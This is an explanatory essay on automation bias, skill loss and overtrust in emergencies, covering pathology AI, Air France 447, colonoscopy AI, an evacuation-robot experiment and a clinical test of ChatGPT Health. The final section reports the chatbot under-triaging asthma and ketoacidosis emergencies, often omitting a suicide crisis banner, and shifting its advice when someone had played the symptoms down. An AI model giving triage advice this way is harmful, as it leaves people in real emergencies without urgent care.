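In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a ten-second countdown ran during half of the estimates. Wrong reversals were larger with the countdown but no more frequent. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25% tumour cells, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. There were 19 wrong reversals in the 280 estimates without the countdown and 19 in the 280 with it. The experts' final figures in those cases missed the truth by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. With only 19 cases on each side, the researchers did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Across all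 the estimates, the countdown increased reliance on the AI by a small but statistically significant amount.

The AI generally improved accuracy, but it did not help experts place their estimates on the correct side of the 25% threshold. Experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, which corrected 29 judgements and made 38 wrong. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give a different answer when they repeat a difficult estimate after two weeks. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often that happens.

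Laboratory studies of other tasks have had mixed results on whether hurrying is harmful. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply with it and did at least as well as the aid.

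In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants judged the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds. A more transparent aid helped them in general but did not cancel the effect of the shorter time.

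Much of this conflict disappears if the aid's accuracy is compared with the person's. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the aid is right with probability a and the person with probability h, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the chance that it is the aid is

a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)].

When a doctor and an AI aid disagree on a yes-or-no question, the aid is more likely to be right if it is more accurate than the doctor. Suppose the aid is right 70% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time when given enough time, and their errors are independent. The aid is then right in only 37% of disagreements, so the doctor should usually overrule it. If hurrying reduces the doctor's accuracy to 65%, the aid is right in 56% of disagreements, and following it is the better choice.

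A rushed doctor may therefore be right to rely more on an aid. This becomes a mistake if the emergency also makes the aid less accurate, as it might when the ambulance crew's first details are wrong. Under the threshold rule, a rushed doctor may still be right to overrule an aid that recommends doing nothing, if wrongly doing nothing would cause more harm than acting unnecessarily.

### Practising with a system that fails

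Most of the experiments on automation have told people that the system can fail, but letting them see it fail appears to work better. In work published in 2006 and 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. These trainees checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that failures were possible, but they did not watch the system any more closely when the aid reported no problem.

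In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid missed two faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest.

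In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%, so after one real failure the students who had only been warned did about as well as those who had been trained.

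Then the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, about equally in both groups. Practice with missed alarms had taught students to watch for missed alarms, but it hadn't made them less likely to follow wrong advice. Training therefore has to include each type of failure that people need to catch.

The study had only 23 usable participants, but *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) found a comparable benefit from practice with wrong diagnoses in a similar simulation with 88 students. All the students knew that the aid was imperfect, and half of them saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave wrong advice at the end, two of those 44 followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not seen it fail (20.4%).

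The students' trust recovered from the early failure after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they checked more thoroughly throughout. They looked at 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure, and did not take measurably longer. This matters in emergencies, where people would not keep up a habit that slowed them down. However, the whole test took place within a few hours, so it does not show that the habit would last for months.

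Checking did not always help. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice had opened every reading that contradicted it. The researchers questioned them immediately afterwards, and four of the five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four remembered the gas flow as normal when it had been far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues called this "looking-but-not-seeing". A hospital that records only whether a doctor opened the test results before accepting a recommendation would count such a case as properly checked.

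Seeing the aid fail early cut the rate at which the students followed wrong advice by more than three-quarters, but some still followed it. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The students' results support that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", but it is too pessimistic as a reason not to train people.

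All of these participants were students using a machine that was new to them, and nobody has shown that the same training would protect an emergency doctor using a language model. The spacecraft aid had a few distinct functions that could fail in a few ways. A language model can omit a diagnosis, misread a test result or recommend the wrong dose, and practice with one of these errors may do little to prepare a doctor for the others. If the Lahore course mostly described such errors, it was more like the warning that all the students received than the experience that protected some of them.

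Medical schools have started to combine teaching about AI with practice using it. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked with a chatbot built into an exercise.

Doctors get the same practice more slowly from ordinary work. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a doctor who reads 50 of its recommendations has a 36% chance of seeing no errors, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. The doctor may also fail to notice an error. Bahner and colleagues dealt with this by telling students after each training session which faults they had detected. A hospital could give doctors the same feedback on simulated cases that include every type of error its own system is known to make.

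## Air France 447 and the loss of practised skill

Practice with a faulty aid can teach people to notice its mistakes, but they also need to be able to do the task themselves if the aid stops working. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, and all 228 people on board died.

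### What the pilots took over

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigators, traces the failure to the speed sensors. These are Pitot probes, tubes that face into the airflow. Computers compare the pressure in the tube, Pt, with the pressure of the surrounding air, Ps. Ignoring the compression of air at high speed, the aircraft's speed is

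v = √(2(Pt − Ps)/ρ),

where ρ is the density of the air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, so Pt fell towards Ps and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. An A330 has three probes so that its computers can reject one bad reading, but a single cloud of ice crystals can affect all three.

When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The normal mode prevents an A330 from stalling even if the pilot holds the stick fully back, but in the new mode the plane could stall, and the crew had only a warning to help them prevent it. At cruising altitude, that warning sounds when the angle between wing and airflow increases by about 1.5 degrees.

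The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The one flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and slowed. The other copilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. The copilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough.

The left-hand speed display recovered after 29 seconds, and all three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected. By then a continuous stall warning was sounding. The pilot had responded by setting take-off thrust and was still raising the nose.

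The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds and stopped just after the captain returned, although the aircraft was still falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. To prevent false alarms, the designers had made the computers ignore the angle-of-attack sensors when all the measured speeds were below 60 knots. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. Anyone who took the silence as a sign of recovery would have been wrong. BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall.

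### What the crew had practised

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–09 training season. The copilot who was flying had done his only four months before the accident. But only the captain's training record includes exercises at high altitude. He had practised a stall at 33,000 feet while qualifying on an older Airbus, and in 1997 he had a session that combined unreliable airspeed with a study of flight at 35,000 feet. In a 2011 interim report, the investigators said the copilots had received no high-altitude training in manual handling or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The captain was out of the cockpit when the autopilot disconnected and returned about a minute and a half later.

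Ordinary flights had given the crew little practice either. In the previous six months, the three pilots had logged 918 hours and made 43 landings between them, or about one landing for every 21 hours. On long flights, the autopilot does most of the other flying.

The accident shows how dangerous a sudden handover from autopilot to crew can be. It is weaker evidence that pilots lose skills by relying on automation, because the copilots may never have learned to fly by hand at that altitude.

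### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem a quarter of a century earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, often because they consider people unreliable, and leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

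Bainbridge thought that automation made both monitoring and taking over harder. People lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens, so the system needs an alarm, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Operators usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average despite being out of practice.

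The operator also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over in seconds has no time for this. One of the Air France copilots had returned from a rest to replace the captain only about ten minutes before the autopilot disconnected. The other had been on duty since take-off, but he too had to work out which instruments to trust while the aircraft was climbing.

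Unlike their successors, the first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned when they ran it by hand. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would so rarely have to intervene.

### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested this argument on 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever switched off all the automatic flying aids to keep in practice.

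The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. During arrival and approach, they kept to their assigned course, height and speed about as well without the autopilot as with it. They had more trouble after abandoning a landing, when a crew has a lot to do at once, but mainly when they used some of the automation. With automatic thrust and on-screen steering guidance, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets by more than ten knots, compared with two when they used neither.

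The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the route.

| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
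| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment, but they often lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner, quoted in Inside Science, called keeping track of this "flat-out intellectual work".

One test closely resembled the Air France failure. The researchers made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong and disabled the messages that would normally identify the fault. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 eventually diagnosed it, but 15 followed the false speed until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, unlike the Air France copilot, but only five added thrust.

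These results support Bainbridge's claims about thinking skills more than her claims about physical ones. She had expected operators to lose the fine timing of their movements, but that timing seems to last if people learn it well. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months.

The 2014 study can't show how much the pilots' skills had declined, because they hadn't taken the same tests years earlier. The copilot in the simulator was also told not to offer advice, so a real crew might have done better. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Inattention during automated flight may have weakened their skills, or they may concentrate less well in general.

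### What regulators require

US rules on recent flying experience partly reflect the difference between physical and thinking skills. According to Casner and colleagues, the rules let pilots fly by sight without passengers after almost two years away from flying, but bar them from flying on instruments after six months. These limits do little to keep airline pilots in practice, because they fly constantly but with the automation on.

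Since March 2019, a newer US rule has required airlines to give pilots "extended envelope training" in a simulator. Pilots fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through departures and arrivals on instruments. They also practise recovering from a full stall, and they repeat these exercises every two years. The rule sets no minimum amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. European regulators also require airline pilots to train in preventing and recovering from a loss of control.

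The exercises cover much of what the Air France copilots lacked, but they may not be enough. In the 2014 study, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better at diagnosing them. Casner and colleagues suspected that such training covered only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault and recommended teaching general strategies, using rare events that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not.

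### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The main medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, which is rarely an emergency but lets researchers measure a doctor's unaided skill. The doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while AI software marks suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

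Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial in which the date determined whether doctors used AI, so they still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted procedures with those from the three months before the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of more than 27 years.

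The doctors' unassisted adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before the AI was introduced to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was more than the 22.4% they found without it but no improvement on their original rate. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that some trials may have exaggerated the value of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

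The centres did not assign patients at random to the periods before and after, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways that the researchers did not record, or the doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the colon.

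The fall was also uneven. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as would happen if those high rates were partly luck. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

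If the AI did cause the fall, three months seems too short for doctors to lose a skill built up over decades, but they may have started to search differently. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was helping them. In a reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called such changes "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors get less practice at the part the AI does and direct their attention elsewhere. They considered this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

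A Norwegian trial has since found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates cannot be compared directly with the Polish ones.

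| Period | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| With AI | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Without AI, while using it for other patients | 22.4% | Not measured | Not measured |
| After removal of AI | Not measured | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Both studies' findings can be true, because doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, while those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that any loss might therefore be temporary. That would be reassuring about doctors' long-term skills, but less reassuring about how they would perform if the software failed in a hospital that normally uses it.

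The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. Three of those seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, describes the evidence on deskilling as inconsistent. The Polish researchers called their own study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials.

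### Keeping a human backup ready

The evidence from pilots shows that a human backup can't be assumed to be a good one. People are a safeguard only if they practise the skill without the machine. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly proposed that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. They also wanted hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately, because a good overall detection rate could hide a decline in what doctors can do alone.

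If the AI works, patients get worse care when doctors practise without it. A review of 20 trials, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure holds in routine care, doctors would find adenomas in about eight fewer of every 100 patients they examined without AI. Doctors can avoid this by practising on simulated cases. When there is time, a doctor in an emergency department could also practise by writing down a diagnosis before reading the AI's.

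Some skills may not be worth practising if the automation is reliable enough. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 uses and a practised operator recovers from 90% of the failures. One use in 10,000 then ends in an accident. A second system fails once in 5,000 uses, but its operator is out of practice and recovers from 40% of the failures. Accidents rise slightly, to 1.2 in 10,000 uses. A third system that fails once in 100,000 uses causes a tenth as many accidents as the first, even if nobody can recover from any of its failures.

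More generally, let f₁ be the old system's failure rate, r the share of failures from which its operator recovers, and f₂ the new system's failure rate. The new system is safer even with no human backup if

f₂ < f₁(1 − r).

This is the best argument for letting a skill lapse, but it depends on knowing f₂. It takes about 300,000 uses without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses, and those uses must include the conditions in which it is likely to fail. Years of flying in clear air would have shown little about how Pitot probes perform in ice crystals. Even if the new system is safer on its own, practice may still be worthwhile if it takes little time and money and the failures are deadly.

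A skill can also lapse safely if there is another backup. For example, a hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy if the AI fails beforehand. Bainbridge thought that a plant should shut itself down automatically where that was simple and cheap. She thought failures that unfold within seconds needed an automatic response, since even a well-practised person would be too slow. She wrote that nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

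The pilots in the 2014 study had trouble navigating without their computer. Near an airport with radar, a controller can often help by giving the crew headings to fly. But a controller can't recover an aircraft from a stall, so pilots have to keep practising that themselves.

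## An evacuation robot that led people the wrong way

Unlike pilots and doctors, who can keep their professional skills in practice, a visitor to a burning office building may know only the door they came in by, and that knowledge can mislead them. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), people often stay where they are when a fire alarm sounds, and some ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. About 100 people died in the 2003 Station nightclub fire, where a crowd blocked its own way out.

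Engineers at Georgia Tech hoped that robots kept in a building could guide people out by a better route. They wanted to know whether anyone would trust such a robot, but ended up more worried that people would trust it too much.

### What happened in the building

Paul Robinette and colleagues reported the experiment in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016). They asked each of 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which a hidden researcher was steering. The robot led each volunteer to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. Nobody had told the volunteers to expect an emergency.

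In the main experiment, the robot took 13 of the 26 participants straight to the meeting room. With the other 13, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the participants were in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants opened the door to find the smoke and the robot, now brightly lit and pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed the robot instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

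The researchers tried other failures on the remaining 16 volunteers. For some, the robot stopped on the way to the room and a researcher said it had broken down. The others saw the robot make a mistake on the way, and in the emergency it pointed them to a dark room partly blocked by furniture.

| What the robot did | People | What they did in the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the meeting room | 13 | All followed it to the back exit |
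| Went to the wrong room and circled | 13 | All followed it to the back exit |
| Broke down | 10 | All followed it or stayed with it |
| Pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | Two went in, two stayed with the robot, two left by the marked exit |

Gizmodo reported how the last six people split. *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people whose robot failed in some way followed it or stood by it. The two exceptions must be the two who left the dark room's doorway for the marked exit, so all ten who saw a breakdown must have followed the robot or stood by it.

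Thirteen people are enough to rule out a large effect of the robot's circling. If the circling had cut each person's chance of following to 50%, the chance of all 13 following would have been 1 in 8,192. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed. If each person's chance had fallen to 80%, all 13 would still have followed about one time in 18.

### Why the simulations predicted something else

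It was reasonable to expect a halving, because the same team had seen one in online experiments. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes how paid online workers looked for the exit of a virtual maze. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to use a guide robot. A good robot found the exit within 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. People who had used a bad robot in the first round reported 53% less trust than those who had used a good one.

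One failure also cut use of the robot by half when the researchers presented the maze as an emergency that the player had to survive, but by only 30% when they offered a cash bonus for speed. Some players kept using a robot they said they no longer trusted, because they thought any guide was better than none.

A later simulation, with 114 participants, was much closer to the physical experiment. A robot led people to a meeting room in a virtual office, either directly or by a roundabout route, and then an emergency began. Again, far fewer people followed the robot if it had got lost earlier.

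People also sometimes followed simulated robots for too long. In pilot tests of the maze, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes without realising that it had failed.

The results probably differed in part because the simulations asked people to accept or decline guidance from the software or the robot. In the real hallway, the robot just pointed, and few people noticed the exit sign. Wagner and colleagues suggest that stress may fix people's attention on the most obvious route and make them more willing to accept instructions. Someone who sees only one way out has no reason to think about the robot's record. This can happen without panic, which is rare in emergencies according to research cited in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020).

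A robot's physical presence may also matter. In an earlier experiment that Wagner and colleagues cite, people threw books in the rubbish when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it did so over a video link. But the Georgia Tech simulations and the staged fire differed in many ways, including who took part, so comparing them can't show which difference was responsible.

### Did people trust the robot?

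The volunteers may not have thought they were in danger. Some said afterwards that they had seen and smelled the smoke but did not feel at immediate risk, and several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment. Wagner reports in a set of slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, that they also gave the emergency low scores for realism. Wagner and colleagues note that people followed the robot whether or not they found the emergency realistic. But with scores that low, there were probably few convinced participants to compare with the rest.

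Ethics rules prevent researchers from putting volunteers in real danger, so every staged fire has this weakness. Booth and colleagues avoided part of it by not telling people they were in an experiment. A robot waited outside a locked student dormitory and asked passers-by to let it in. Fifteen people later said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them had let it in anyway. That suggests people defer to robots outside the laboratory too, although those 13 may have thought a bomb very unlikely.

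Another possible explanation is that the volunteers were obeying the researchers. They had agreed to follow this robot a few minutes earlier and could have assumed that the instruction still applied. The breakdowns are some evidence against this, because a researcher had told those ten people that the robot was broken and none of them abandoned it. But they could have assumed that someone had fixed it, since it was now lit up and giving directions.

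It may also have been sensible to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway that people had come through, and a building's emergency robot might well know that the fire was near the entrance. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that fire has blocked the entrance. They expect the robot to point elsewhere 80% of the time if the entrance is blocked, and 20% of the time, by mistake, if it is clear. Once it points elsewhere, the chance that the entrance is blocked is

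(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

The back exit is then the better choice unless it is at least as likely as the other exit to be unusable. People who saw the robot circle should be less confident in this inference, but a robot that steers badly may still have an accurate map of the exits.

This defence works poorly for the dark room, where people could see that there was no obvious exit. Two of the six went in anyway, squeezing past a couch. The two who stayed with the robot until the researchers fetched them are harder to interpret. Standing still could be fatal in a real fire, but it makes sense for someone who thinks the fire is fake and is waiting for a researcher. All six said afterwards that they would not trust the robot again.

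The study's design can't fully rule out any of these three explanations. A simpler explanation, that people had missed the robot's earlier mistake, is unlikely because most of them reported noticing it. Asking people whether they trusted the robot didn't settle the matter either. Of those asked, 81% said that following the robot meant they had trusted it, but Wagner and colleagues suspect that they inferred this trust from having just followed it.

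Every volunteer met the robot, so the experiment also did not measure which exit people would have chosen without one. Another group could have seen a lit arrow pointing to the back exit instead of the robot. If they had all followed the arrow, the experiment would be better evidence of how people respond to directions in smoke than of their trust in robots.

### Groups, crowds and fire wardens

A larger physical experiment found almost the same willingness to follow. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning during what seemed to be an ordinary robot study. A robot then offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The experiment involved 112 people, some alone and some in groups, and about 95% followed. Because the exit was real, this is evidence that people will accept a robot's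 guidance, but not in itself evidence of overreliance.

People may be much less willing to follow a robot when others are running the other way. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review by Wagner, reports a simulation that varied whether others ran the other way and how well the robot had performed earlier. In one version a single robot led the person all the way out, and in the other, stationary robots each pointed towards the next.

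| Situation | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

The crowd discouraged people from following the robot more than the robot's mistake did. This influence can be harmful if the robot is right and the crowd is heading for a blocked exit, because it makes people reject good advice. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes plans for physical tests in which actors ignore the robot's directions. Those tests would be valuable because simulations have already failed to predict well what people do in a smoky hallway.

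Wagner's review describes a test by another group in which a physical robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees, though it still shortened the evacuation. The Georgia Tech result, in which nearly everyone followed the robot, may therefore depend on the robot and the setting.

People also respond to human authority. In *A Virtual Reality Exit Choice Experiment to Assess*, Lu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) had 131 participants choose an exit during a fire in a virtual metro station. Instructions from fire wardens, who appeared as either metro staff or firefighters, and other people's behaviour both affected their choices. The wardens' influence depended on their perceived authority. The experiment had no robot, but its results make it less surprising that people followed a robot labelled as emergency equipment.

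*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), the most recent robot study, had 56 people evacuate a virtual building. It examined how robots should get out of people's way, so it adds little on whether people should follow them.

### Making wrong directions less dangerous

If almost everyone goes where a robot points, the robot is in effect making the decision, and its mistakes become theirs. The 2016 paper concluded that such robots must never fail, or must make it obvious to people when they have, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

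Evacuation robots can't realistically be perfect. Wagner's review notes that a robot with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists. A fault indicator might not be enough, since people did not abandon the robot even when a researcher told them it had broken down. A robot that detects a fault would probably be safer if it switched off its lights and lowered its arms, so that it gave no directions.

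Wagner recommends that developers deploy evacuation robots only after showing that they do no harm. Wagner also recommends making the robots seem authoritative so that people comply. This makes the safety requirement more important, because an authoritative manner makes people more likely to follow bad directions as well as good ones.

A robot that gives its reasons would help people judge whether to follow it. Robinette and Howard's *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots* describes an early simulation of a shopping mall fire in which four of the 15 volunteers said they lost trust when the robot passed a clearly marked exit to reach one further away. Volunteers suggested that the robot should explain why. A message such as "The other exit is blocked" gives people something they may be able to check. But in the team's later simulations, an apology or a promise to do better could also persuade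 people to follow the robot again if it came at the moment of the emergency, even though neither was evidence that the robot would now lead them the right way.

Knowing the building might protect people better. Six of the mall volunteers said they followed the robots until they understood the layout, then took whichever way seemed fastest. An office worker who knows that the dark room is a storeroom has a reason not to enter it. But the same worker may be too used to one door to believe a robot that correctly points elsewhere. Fire drills could reduce both errors if they taught people a second way out and included a robot that sometimes pointed the wrong way.

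None of these experiments compared people who knew the building with people who did not, people who had practised a drill with people who had not, or trained staff with visitors, although Wagner lists familiarity with the building among the factors worth studying. A trial of drills could be fairly small. If 95% of people without a drill and 80% of those who had practised followed a robot towards a dead end, about 75 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

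## Chatbots consulted by the public in a medical emergency

Most people know little about medicine, just as the Georgia Tech volunteers knew little about the building they had to leave. A parent whose child is wheezing at midnight can now ask a chatbot whether to wait, see a doctor in the morning or go to hospital. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Most of those questions are probably routine, but when one concerns an emergency, no dispatcher or doctor checks the answer before someone acts on it.

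### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York started testing it two days later. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), used 60 cases written by clinicians. The cases covered 30 situations, each described once with vital signs and test results and once without.

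The researchers submitted each case in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether there was an obstacle to getting care, and whether a remark played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each version, which produced 960 responses. Half of the cases had only one right answer.

| Right answer | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
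|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 52% under-triage rate for emergencies that made the news comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses. It did the same in 5 of 32 responses about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

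After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to these cases. Across all six conditions, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, compared with 52% for the original two conditions. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers chose.

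The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In one version of the case, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. Someone breathing hard should clear carbon dioxide quickly, so a raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough. In 13 of 16 responses to that version, ChatGPT Health still advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Its explanations mentioned that the patient could speak in full sentences. When it underrated the urgency of ketoacidosis cases, it usually named the condition correctly.

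This pattern limits the tool's value in an emergency. Many people would call an ambulance for a stroke without asking a chatbot, but they would be more likely to want advice about an illness that is slowly getting worse.

ChatGPT Health can also display a banner with the number of a US suicide crisis line, but the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses about suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, where the patient had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when the message also included test results and vital signs.

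### When a friend says it is nothing

In half of the variations, the message mentioned that someone had played down the symptoms. Where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both acceptable, ChatGPT Health's recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with this reassurance (13.3%) and 8 of 240 without it (3.3%). The odds of a shift are the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that did not, so the simple odds ratio is

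(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reported an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). Their figure is higher because it compares odds within each case, and some cases were much more likely to shift than others.

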